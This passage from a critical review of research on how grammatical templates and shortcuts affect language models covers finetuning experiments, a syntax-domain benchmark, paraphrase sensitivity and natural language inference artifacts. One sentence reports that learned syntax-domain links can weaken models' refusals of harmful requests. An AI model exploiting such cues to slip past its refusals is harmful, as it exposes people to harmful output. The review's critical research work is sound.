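O'Neill and colleagues also taught facts one after another, and there repetition did much more damage. After a model was taught 20 facts by repetition, its accuracy on the first 19 was 1%, compared with 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples. The damage depended on how the later facts were taught, and varied training on an earlier fact did not clearly protect it. This supports the idea that finetuning on stock sentences can make a model worse at using what it already knew. However, much of the stored information seems to survive.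 For facts on which a model failed every question, a median of 69% of the increase in the statement's log-probability from training remained.

### What the published errors suggest

Narrow recall predicts nothing in particular about wrong answers, so these are a natural place to look for the other two explanations. Shaib and colleagues publish a random sample of seven cases in which the 7B Instruct model completed a fact correctly in its own template and wrongly in another. Four of the seven are nonsense sentences, and none of those answers clearly suits its template. The other three are grammatical:

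| Subject and expected object | Relation the template came from | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catalonia, Spain | instance of | "province" |
| Tarn-et-Garonne, France | instance of | "river" |
| United Kingdom, London | country | "England" |

All three answers are the right type for the borrowed template. "Instance of" gives the kind of thing a subject is, and "province" is at least close for Catalonia, a Spanish region made up of four provinces. Tarn-et-Garonne is a French department named after two rivers. Template pull and a missing relation would each produce answers like these.

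Ordinary English could also explain these answers. The "instance of" sentence runs "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding …", and a common noun has to come next. "Its corresponding Spain" is ungrammatical, so the expected answer is one a fluent writer would avoid. A model that had never seen the finetuning data might well write "province" too, or associate the United Kingdom with England. Testing the original OLMo-2 models on the same sentences would show how many of these answers the finetuning produced.

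Shaib and colleagues also count one of the errors on nonsense sentences as support for their view. Given a nonsense sentence about Ontario, the model answered "the Ottawa River" instead of "Toronto". They call this answer typical of the template's domain, which they give as "instance of", but their table of errors lists the template under headquarters location, a domain the answer does not fit.

Accuracy on the cross-domain EXACT, SYNONYM and ANTONYM prompts was between 0.35 and 0.56 across the six models. It would have been close to zero if the models had always supplied what the borrowed template had gone with in training. Missing relations can explain the higher accuracy, because many subjects have no suitable answer for the borrowed template. Paris has no genre, so a model given Paris in the "genre" sentence might reasonably complete it with the fact it learned about Paris. The United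 Kingdom does have a continent, so "Europe" is a good completion of the "continent" sentence, even if the answer key lists a different object.

The researchers could test this without further training by dividing the cross-domain items according to whether the subject also had a training fact for the borrowed template's relation. If the missing relation is responsible, accuracy should be much lower for subjects that had such a fact, whereas narrow recall predicts no such difference.

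### A rough division of the loss

The published scores also allow a comparison that Shaib and colleagues do not make. An in-domain PARAPHRASE prompt and a cross-domain EXACT prompt both take a fact out of its trained template. The paraphrase uses a pattern that should belong to no relation, while the cross-domain prompt uses one that belongs to another relation. If narrow recall were the only cause, both should lower accuracy by about the same amount. Subtracting the cross-domain EXACT score from the in-domain PARAPHRASE score therefore gives a crude estimate of the extra harm from using another relation's template.

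| Model | In-domain EXACT | In-domain PARAPHRASE | Cross-domain EXACT | Loss in a new pattern | Further loss in a borrowed template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 7B Instruct | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 13B Instruct | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 1B Base | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 7B Base | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
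| 13B Base | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the smallest and largest models lose accuracy for different reasons. The 1B models lose most of it as soon as the pattern is new, which is consistent with narrow recall. The 13B models lose little accuracy on a new pattern and lose most of it only in another domain's template, which is consistent with template pull or a missing relation. The total fall is similar at both sizes, so the total alone would not show that the causes differ.

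The estimate is weak, mainly because the two prompts differ in their words as well as their patterns. The in-domain paraphrase keeps words from the fact's own training sentence, while the cross-domain prompt uses words from another relation's sentence. A cross-domain PARAPHRASE prompt helps to separate these effects, because it is based on the other relation's sentence but should not have that sentence's trained pattern. The 13B Instruct model scored 0.50 on those prompts. Of its further loss of 0.44, 0.34 therefore appears when the prompt is based on another relation's sentence but has a new pattern, and only 0.10 is added when the trained pattern is restored. For the other five models, restoring the trained pattern lowers accuracy by between 0.02 and 0.18.

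The larger models seem to identify the relation largely from the words. If grammar were the main cause of the loss, most of it should appear with the trained pattern, but it does not. Relying on words is compatible with a missing relation, since a model can use any feature of the sentence to work out which fact to supply. It is harder to reconcile with template pull, at least the form that depends on part-of-speech tags.

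Even this is uncertain because the paraphrases change more than the grammar. The one for "country" contains "a fundamental association exists", which resembles the opening of the "instance of" sentence, so it may not be neutral between relations. Each model also had only one reported training run, so a difference of 0.10 could be partly chance.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

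The most useful change would be to name the relation in every sentence while giving each relation its own pattern. For example, a model could learn about many invented countries from sentences like "The capital of Velmora is Dorun" and "Velmora has as its continent Eskia", with capitals always in the first pattern and continents always in the second. The test would then put the continent both in the capital's pattern and in a pattern not used for either relation.

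| Test sentence | Template pull | Narrow recall | Missing relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The continent of Velmora is …" | Dorun | Unreliable | Eskia |
| "Velmora's continent is …" | Eskia | Unreliable | Eskia |

If a model answered "Dorun" to the first sentence, a pattern would have overridden a word, but this would not prove that the tags were responsible. The cause could instead be the last three words, which the sentence shares with the capital sentence, since Pythia was very sensitive to final words. Testing versions with other small words from the same grammatical classes would help to distinguish these explanations. The test uses invented countries because a pretrained model has already learned where Kenya is.

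In one experiment, Jang and colleagues taught a model capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years together, all in the pattern "The [relation] of X is Y." Because the pattern was the same for every relation, the model had to use the relation word, and it completed between 98% and 99.5% of the statements correctly. A model can evidently use the word when the pattern does not identify the relation. This leaves open whether it follows the word or the pattern when they disagree.

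A second experiment would keep one template per fact but spread the templates evenly across the relations, so that "country" facts appeared in all 17 templates and no template indicated a relation. The sentences would again have to name the relation, because otherwise the model could not learn two facts about the same subject. If narrow recall is the cause, moving a fact to a different template would still lower accuracy. If template pull is the cause, accuracy would fall little or not at all, because no template would be associated with a particular kind of answer.

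Two-stage training could remove narrow recall instead. The model would first practise on unrelated facts, each written in every template, and then learn the target facts with one template per relation. If its accuracy still fell across domains, the reason would probably not be difficulty with an unfamiliar form. Repeating the training with several random seeds, such as the eight Jang and colleagues used in their main comparisons, would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

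Finally, a scorer should classify each cross-domain error by which of the 17 relations the answer would suit, without knowing which template produced it. Template pull and a missing relation both predict that errors will cluster on the template's own relation, but narrow recall does not. The scorer would also need answers to the same sentences from the models before finetuning, because an ending like "its corresponding" calls for a common noun whether or not a model has been finetuned. If Shaib and colleagues kept their models' answers, most of this would require only new scoring.

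## Testing models that are already trained

In the synthetic experiment, Shaib and colleagues knew which template went with which relation because they had written the training data. Outsiders rarely know this about a finished model, so the researchers designed a benchmark that infers these pairings from the model's answers. They used it on four models that they had not finetuned.

### Sorting prompts by whether the model succeeds

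A tester first collects templates, either from a dataset's own list, as with Flan, or by extracting recurring tag sequences from the prompts. The tester then puts every input, such as a tweet to classify, into every template. Twenty tweets and five templates produce 100 EXACT prompts. Putting the same tweets into SYNONYM, ANTONYM, DISFLUENT and PARAPHRASE versions of each template adds another 400.

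The model answers the EXACT prompts first. If it classifies a tweet correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, the first three count as in-domain for that tweet and the other two as cross-domain. The model then answers the reworded versions, and the tester compares its accuracy in the two groups. As before, the results suggest a syntactic shortcut if in-domain accuracy is high on every wording that keeps the tags but cross-domain accuracy is much lower.

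In the benchmark, a template counts as in-domain if the model got the answer right, whereas in the synthetic experiment it was in-domain for a fact if the two had gone together in training. Shaib and colleagues use correct answers as a stand-in for training data that a tester may be unable to examine, assuming that a model does better with templates it has learned to associate with the task. But a model can also fail because the wording is clumsy, or because the tweet is ambiguous and the model was almost as likely to give one label as another.

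The procedure also doesn't require a cross-domain template to come from another task. Templates 3 and 5 could be two more ways of asking for a tweet's mood. If so, the comparison involves only one domain, and a drop in accuracy can't show that the model mistook one domain for another.

The benchmark also drops any input that the model answers correctly in every template, since that input has no cross-domain prompts. This makes sense for calculating a gap, but it removes the inputs that the model handles most reliably, so the remaining scores don't show how often the model fails at the task overall. The filter also makes one of the six behaviour profiles very hard to observe, because a model that had memorised a tweet's label would get the tweet right in every template and the benchmark would drop it.

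### Results on Flan prompts

Shaib and colleagues took their prompts from FlanV2, a version of Flan included in Tulu 3, the instruction data used to post-train OLMo-2. The main results cover the tweets of Sentiment140 and E-SNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted an answer as correct if the model's reply contained the right label.

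Each cell gives in-domain accuracy before the arrow and cross-domain accuracy after it.

| Task and model | SYNONYM | ANTONYM | DISFLUENT | PARAPHRASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140: OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Sentiment140: GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Sentiment140: GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
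| Sentiment140: Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| E-SNLI: OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| E-SNLI: GPT-4o | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| E-SNLI: GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| E-SNLI: Llama-4-Maverick | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

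Accuracy on Sentiment140 SYNONYM prompts falls by 0.37 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Shaib and colleagues conclude from results like these that even large, fully post-trained models rely on the link between syntax and domain.

The other columns fit that conclusion less well. A model that relies on the template should do well on in-domain nonsense, but OLMo-2-7B got only 15% of it right on Sentiment140 and 33% on E-SNLI. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o did twice as well with nonsense instructions as with synonyms. If it were relying on the tag sequence, it should have done at least as well with synonyms, which keep both the tags and the meaning.

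A gap that depends on the tags should mostly disappear on PARAPHRASE. For OLMo-2-7B on Sentiment140, however, the gap is 0.35 on paraphrases, almost the same as the 0.37 on synonyms, so something other than the exact syntax must account for most of it.

Shaib and colleagues attribute Llama-4-Maverick's results to memorisation, because its E-SNLI scores hardly change across domains. But the filter should have removed memorised items, and an ANTONYM score of 0.53 is not high. On Sentiment140, the model's accuracy on antonyms falls from 0.67 to 0.22. Despite the memorisation explanation, the paper's abstract lists Llama-4-Maverick among the models in which the syntactic correlation occurs.

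Of the four models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative, since a model can't have learned a link from prompts it never saw.

They also tested three of the models on Newsroom and on Sensemaking, a common-sense task. They scored Newsroom summaries by ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, and chose a cut-off for "correct" where the scores seemed to separate. On Newsroom, SYNONYM accuracy fell by 0.17 for OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o-mini and by 0.43 for GPT-4o. On Sensemaking, it fell by 0.16 to 0.23.

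GPT-4o's Newsroom results come closest to the syntactic profile. Its accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.38 on synonyms, from 0.63 to 0.25 on antonyms and from 0.52 to 0.25 on nonsense, but only from 0.70 to 0.62 on paraphrases. The large falls occur where the template stays the same, as expected under the hypothesis. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on this task fell more on paraphrases (by 0.27) than on any wording that keeps the template.

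Shaib and colleagues also report that learned associations between syntax and domain can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### How sorting creates a gap

Sorting prompts by success produces a gap even when no template is linked to a domain. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 EXACT prompts right, and each reworded prompt has the same outcome as its original 80% of the time, for whatever reason. Then 40 of the 50 rewordings of successful prompts will succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 rewordings of failed prompts.

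| | Reworded prompt right | Reworded prompt wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right ("in-domain") | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Original wrong ("cross-domain") | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| All prompts | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

The benchmark would show a fall from 0.80 to 0.20, although rewording had no effect on overall accuracy. In general, the expected gap is the chance of success on the second prompt after a success on the first, minus the chance after a failure on the first. The gap is zero only if the two outcomes are independent, which they almost never are when the prompts share a tweet, a set of labels and most of an instruction.

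A study of ordinary questions shows how large such gaps can be. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models questions from four benchmarks, together with paraphrases that had passed automated checks for unchanged meaning. They then compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common outcome across the paraphrases. These are the results for GPT-4o:

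| Benchmark | Accuracy: original → paraphrases | Right on paraphrases if original right | Right on paraphrases if original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 19.8% → 16.3% | 68.1% | 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.6% → 56.3% | 88.8% | 14.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% → 93.2% | 98.0% | 17.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 79.2% → 79.2% | 93.9% | 23.3% |

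Overall accuracy barely changed on three of the four benchmarks and fell by 3.4 points on SimpleQA. But when the questions are grouped by whether GPT-4o answered the original wording correctly, gaps of 65 to 81 points appear. The largest SYNONYM gap that Shaib and colleagues found for GPT-4o was 43 points.

The comparison isn't exact, because much of the gap in these data comes from the difficulty of the questions. If GPT-4o hasn't learned a fact, it will usually answer incorrectly however the question is worded. In the benchmark, a tweet that the model gets right with some templates and wrong with others contributes prompts to both groups, which partly balances difficulty. But sorting the prompts into these groups still creates a gap between the wordings of that tweet. If a template fails because it is clumsy or leaves out a useful hint, its synonym version will probably fail for the same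 reason.

Sorting also explains why the gaps differ between wordings. The more a reworded prompt resembles its original, the more often the two should have the same outcome, so synonyms should produce the largest gap and nonsense the smallest. For OLMo-2-7B on Sentiment140, the gap is 0.37 on synonyms and 0.01 on nonsense. If the model relied on tags, the gap on nonsense should be substantial too.

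The models may still use syntactic cues. A real shortcut would add to any gap that sorting creates, but the published scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Small samples and helpful prompts

Shaib and colleagues don't report how many prompts each score is based on, but the scores suggest that the number was small. Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50, which are all rounded sixths. Its cross-domain scores are all ninths. GPT-4o-mini's scores are eighths in-domain and ninths across domains, and GPT-4o's are sixteenths and fourteenths. Scores from hundreds of prompts would rarely all fall on such simple fractions. The number of prompts could be a small multiple of these denominators, but it may well be as low as six, in which case one answer changes the score by 17 percentage points.

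OLMo-2-7B's groups on Sentiment140 must be somewhat larger. The smallest sizes that fit its scores are 39 prompts in-domain and 21 across domains.

If the smallest sample sizes are right, GPT-4o answered 11 of 16 in-domain synonyms correctly and 5 of 14 across domains. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise about 14% of the time if the true rates were equal. For GPT-4o-mini's fall from 8 of 8 to 4 of 9, the probability is about 3%. But the two main tasks involve 32 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one result at that level. Several prompts also share the same tweet, so these calculations understate the real uncertainty.

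Both tasks have three labels, so a model that guessed at random would be right about a third of the time. Several scores are close to this, including OLMo-2-7B's 0.33 on E-SNLI nonsense. In the cross-domain group, scores well below a third can result from sorting, because a model that repeats its original wrong answer will be wrong again. Sorting can't explain OLMo-2-7B's 0.15 on in-domain nonsense. Perhaps the model often responded without giving a label, which the scoring would count as an error.

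High scores on nonsense are equally hard to interpret, because the prompts keep the text and the list of labels, and a model may be able to infer the task from those alone. This would explain how Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.83 on nonsense and GPT-4o scored 0.89 on the E-SNLI version, even if neither had learned a link to a tag sequence.

The antonym scores are harder still to interpret, given the answer key's treatment of "not".

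### General sensitivity to phrasing

A model's answers may also depend on wording in ways unrelated to domain. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) measured a particularly strong effect of this kind in 31 open models. Each prompt made a false statement and then asked about it, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model could give the memorised answer, Warsaw, or follow the prompt and say London.

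The researchers kept the false statement fixed and tried five ways of prompting for the capital. Besides the question, they used "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". They tested each wording on 2,000 prompts per model and recorded which of the two cities the model assigned a higher probability.

Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when given the question. It preferred the memorised capital 71% of the time when given "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time when that sentence began with "Of course". This 95-point gap between the most and least favourable wordings was the largest in the study, although the abstract gives a maximum of 80. Among the Pythia models, the gap grew from 23 points at 160 million parameters to 90 points at 12 billion. For the four GPT-2 models, which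 are older and small, the gap was only 7 to 16 points.

All five wordings express the same relation in the same subject area, so a syntactic link to another domain can't explain these swings. Part of the effect may be reasonable, because "of course" suggests common knowledge, which favours Warsaw, while "I learned that" suggests something the speaker has just found out. Fouilhé and colleagues concede they don't know which linguistic features are responsible.

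The study measured a choice between two answers, each of which the model had some reason to give. Wording seems to matter less when there is no such conflict. Across the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, average accuracy on paraphrases was usually within five points of accuracy on the originals, and always within 7.3. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to attend to first in a decision, compared 262 pairs of prompts and found no statistically reliable effect of rewording in four models. It does not rule out an effect from other rewordings.

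General sensitivity can therefore range from undetectable to very large, depending on the task and the model. A test for syntax-domain reliance has to measure and subtract it in each case.

### A design that separates the two effects

One way to do this is to ask for two tasks in two grammatical patterns. "What is the mood of this tweet?" and "What is the gist of this article?" have the same tags. So do "Give the overall mood of this tweet" and "Write a brief summary of this article". All four instructions make sense. Suppose that in a model's training data, questions about mood usually have the first pattern and requests for summaries usually have the second. The tester would then measure accuracy on all four combinations. The figures here are invented:

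| Kind of effect | Tweet, "What is …" | Tweet, "Give …" | Article, "What is …" | Article, "Write …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Syntax-domain reliance | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

If the model simply does worse with commands than with questions, switching from questions to commands lowers accuracy by 0.15 on both tasks. If it relies on the link between task and pattern from training, accuracy on each task falls when it appears in the other's pattern. The tweet scores are the same in both rows, so tweets alone can't distinguish the two effects. The difference between the two tasks' changes in accuracy can, because it is 0 in the first row and 0.30 in the second.

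This design also avoids the problem with sorting, because the training data determine which pattern belongs to which task before the model answers anything. Testers can use it on OLMo-2, whose training data are public, but for GPT-4o they would have to guess which patterns go with which tasks.

The comparison would need many patterns for each task, since any single pair might differ for unrelated reasons. A permutation test could then show whether the link with training matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses such a test on prompts that ask a model to grade other models' work. The researchers labelled 50 prompts by features of their wording, then shuffled the labels 10,000 times while keeping the tasks, items and models the same. Here, the tester would shuffle the assignment of patterns to tasks. If the effect under the true assignment was no larger than under most of the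 shuffled ones, there would be no evidence of a syntactic link.

The rewordings also need checking by someone who doesn't know how the tested models responded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* has a good procedure for this. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts, and two others independently judged whether the rewrite was acceptable. The researchers dropped a prompt, rather than repairing it, if either judge objected. They didn't use the tested models' answers to choose which prompts to keep.

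A simple baseline for the nonsense prompts would give the model the tweet and the three labels with no instruction. If accuracy were as high as with the nonsense instruction, the tag sequence would be contributing nothing. A second version could keep the nonsense instruction but leave out the labels, to test whether the instruction alone leads the model to name a mood.

Even a well-controlled difference between prompts would not fully identify the cause. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, criticises an earlier image-recognition test for comparing accuracy on images that naturally contain a cue with accuracy on images that do not. This comparison measures a correlation, not how much the cue itself contributes. The benchmark has a similar limitation, because the prompts in its two groups can differ in many ways besides their link to a domain.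 As with the synthetic facts, also training a copy of the model with the patterns mixed across tasks would provide stronger evidence.

### Older models and the lack of a rerun

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and OLMo-2-7B date from 2024 and Llama-4-Maverick from April 2025. Developers had released several newer generations of models by December 2026, but no one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on them. Researchers have, however, traced other phrasing failures in newer models to their training data.

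The results of a rerun are hard to predict. Faghih and colleagues report that larger Qwen3 models were generally more consistent across paraphrases than smaller ones, and that reasoning at length before answering improved consistency on average. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's original answer and its usual answer to the paraphrases received different grades on 15.7% of questions without reasoning and 8.0% with it. On SimpleQA, which depends more on recalling obscure facts, reasoning raised the share from 16.3% to 20.2%.

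If a more accurate model classified nearly every tweet correctly in every template, the filter would discard nearly all of the data, and the reported gap would come from the few tweets the model still classified inconsistently. That gap could be as large as OLMo-2's even if the model almost never made a mistake.

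## Grammatical cues in inference and mathematics tests

The form of a sentence can affect a model's answer in at least three ways. It can signal the domain, as when a pattern common in geography questions leads a model to name a country. It can signal the answer, for instance if most training examples containing "not" have the same label. It can also make a problem hard to parse, so that a model misidentifies who did what even though no cue misled it. Accuracy may fall in all three cases when the wording changes, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

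Shaib and colleagues study cues to the domain, whereas much of the older research on grammar and shortcuts is about cues to the answer. This older work comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails or contradicts another (the hypothesis), as in E-SNLI. Researchers label a pair "neutral" if neither relation holds.

### Answers without the premise

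The two best-known datasets are SNLI and MNLI. To build them, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis to fit each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give this example from SNLI, where the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

| Label | Content of the hypothesis |
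|---|---|
| Entailment | The dock has "at least three people" on it |
| Neutral | The woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family" |
| Contradiction | The woman is "not taking money" for the sticks |

Hypotheses often contain hints about their labels because the workers who wrote them tended to make the premise vaguer for entailment, add a purpose for neutral, and add a negation for contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, which draws its premises from ten kinds of speech and writing, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

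In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their model did better than always guessing the most common label. Many answers could be guessed from a single word. In SNLI, for example, "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions.

In one dataset, the cue was whether the hypothesis was grammatical. The dataset's creators made hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise, and bad replacements could produce ungrammatical sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of the hypotheses that their classifier labelled correctly and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others. A model could therefore do better than chance by labelling ungrammatical hypotheses as not entailed.

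A model can sometimes guess correctly without the premise by using ordinary knowledge instead of a shortcut, as when it accepts "Experts were sentient" from what it knows about people. But a negation in the hypothesis doesn't make it contradict the premise, so a model that relies on negation will fail when the workers' habits no longer apply.

### Three heuristics

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied cues that depend on how the two sentences relate. They proposed that models learn three heuristics, each of which leads them to predict entailment too readily.

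| Heuristic: a premise entails … | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor", so "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", so "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
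| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit in it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", so "The actor slept" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

In the failing overlap example, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the premise says that the actor paid. The words "the actor danced" appear together in the next premise, although the doctor danced. "The artist slept" is a complete clause in the last premise, but it follows "if", so the artist may not have slept.

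MNLI's training data does little to discourage these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to treat negation as an exception and still apply the overlap heuristic everywhere else.

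HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built to test the heuristics. Half the pairs support a heuristic and half contradict it. Four models trained on MNLI labelled nearly all the supporting pairs correctly. On the contradicting pairs, where guessing would score 50%, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% when subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People who took the test on a crowdsourcing site were about equally accurate on supporting and contradicting pairs (75% and 77%), so their errors did not follow the heuristics.

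The heuristics predict which wrong answer a model will give, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy alone. Adding 30,000 examples similar to those in HANS to the training data led most of the models to do very well on the test, which suggests that the original data was a large part of the problem.

McCoy and colleagues call all three heuristics syntactic, but a model that relies on lexical overlap ignores syntax, because it uses the words and disregards their order. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is supposed to show almost the reverse, a model using the grammar and disregarding the words. HANS is therefore a precedent for shortcut learning in language, but not for reliance on part-of-speech templates.

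The weakness persists when researchers train the same kind of model in the ordinary way. *UNMASK* reports that BERT-base averaged 9.5% on the misleading overlap items, with a spread slightly larger than that average. Evidence about larger models is less direct. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored highest on the metaphor inference datasets whose premises and hypotheses were most similar. Those datasets also differ in other ways, such as sentence length, so the comparison can't show that the model used overlap as a shortcut.

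### Inference without nouns

Another way to look for cues is to remove most of a sentence's content. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed whole classes of words from inference items. When they removed nouns, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. BERT correctly labelled one item as a contradiction even though the premise had become "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a".

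That example also shows a limit of the method. A correct label on a damaged item can come from a spurious cue or from a sensible inference from the remaining words. Here, "not all" and "every single" conflict whatever the missing nouns were, so a careful reader might give the same answer.

Talman and colleagues compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset built to be harder to solve with cues. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Writers received a passage and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a strong model would misclassify. They saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try again. Other people then checked the items the model had misclassified. Because the models had been trained on SNLI and MNLI, they would seldom have misclassified a hypothesis with a familiar cue.

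Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the deletion tests on eight large language models. A fall from 90% to 60% means something different from a fall from 60% to 30%, so they measured how much of a model's above-chance performance remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa, an older model trained on MNLI for comparison, scored 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% on items without nouns. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so its R score is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or about 72. An R of 100 would mean no loss of accuracy, and an R of 0 would mean accuracy had fallen to chance.

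Deletion can also make a model favour one label. With nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. Where possible, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score across all items before choosing the label with the highest score. The correction raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49, so uncorrected accuracy would have greatly understated what the model could still do.

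| System | R without nouns, MNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size makes little difference, as the two OLMo 3 models show.

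Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before it answers, keeps nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning changes the pattern, because it comes from one model and 400 items per task, and the researchers could not correct the model's scores for any preference for one label. Mistral Large 3 keeps 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI, a ratio of about one and a half, so the researchers' claim that every system except Grok keeps at least twice as much on MNLI isn't quite right.

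### Memorised items or surviving cues

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a language model might recognise its items even with the nouns missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in several ways. They had Qwen3.8-27B fill in a hidden word from each item, and it succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI. They also used a score based on the probability a model assigns to the rarest words in an item. OLMo 3 32B scored highest on the first two parts of ANLI, probably because it had been trained on the Wikipedia passages behind them.

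OLMo's public training data allow a more direct check. The researchers searched an earlier OLMo training collection for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found matches for 72% of the premises in the first part of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI. If familiarity with the text protected a model from the deletions, they should have hurt performance less on ANLI than on MNLI, but they did not. Within each dataset, performance was also no better on items with a familiar premise. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and the average difference was close to zero. The search would miss reworded copies, and no one outside the companies can run it for GPT-4o or the other hosted models.

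If cues are responsible, removing the nouns or the premise should cost a model fewer points on items that a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone. This was true of Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo 3 models on MNLI. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these items than on the rest without nouns, and 18.1 points less without the premise. But GPT-4o lost more points on them when nouns were missing, and the other hosted models mostly showed no difference.

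The advantage in the three open models reversed when only nouns and verbs remained. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to the loss of function words, including negations. But the deletion also removes adjectives and adverbs, and taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs. In their full results, putting adverbs back raised R on MNLI by 19 to 24 points in the four open models, but by at most 5 points on ANLI. Putting adjectives back instead helped on both datasets. One would expect this pattern if adverbs such as "not" carried a cue that is much more useful in MNLI, although adverbs also matter to inference that doesn't rely on shortcuts.

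### New items in two styles

The best test of memorisation uses items that no model can have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended one. The final set had 368 items, including 168 in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid those cues, and some pairs taken from revised Wikipedia articles.

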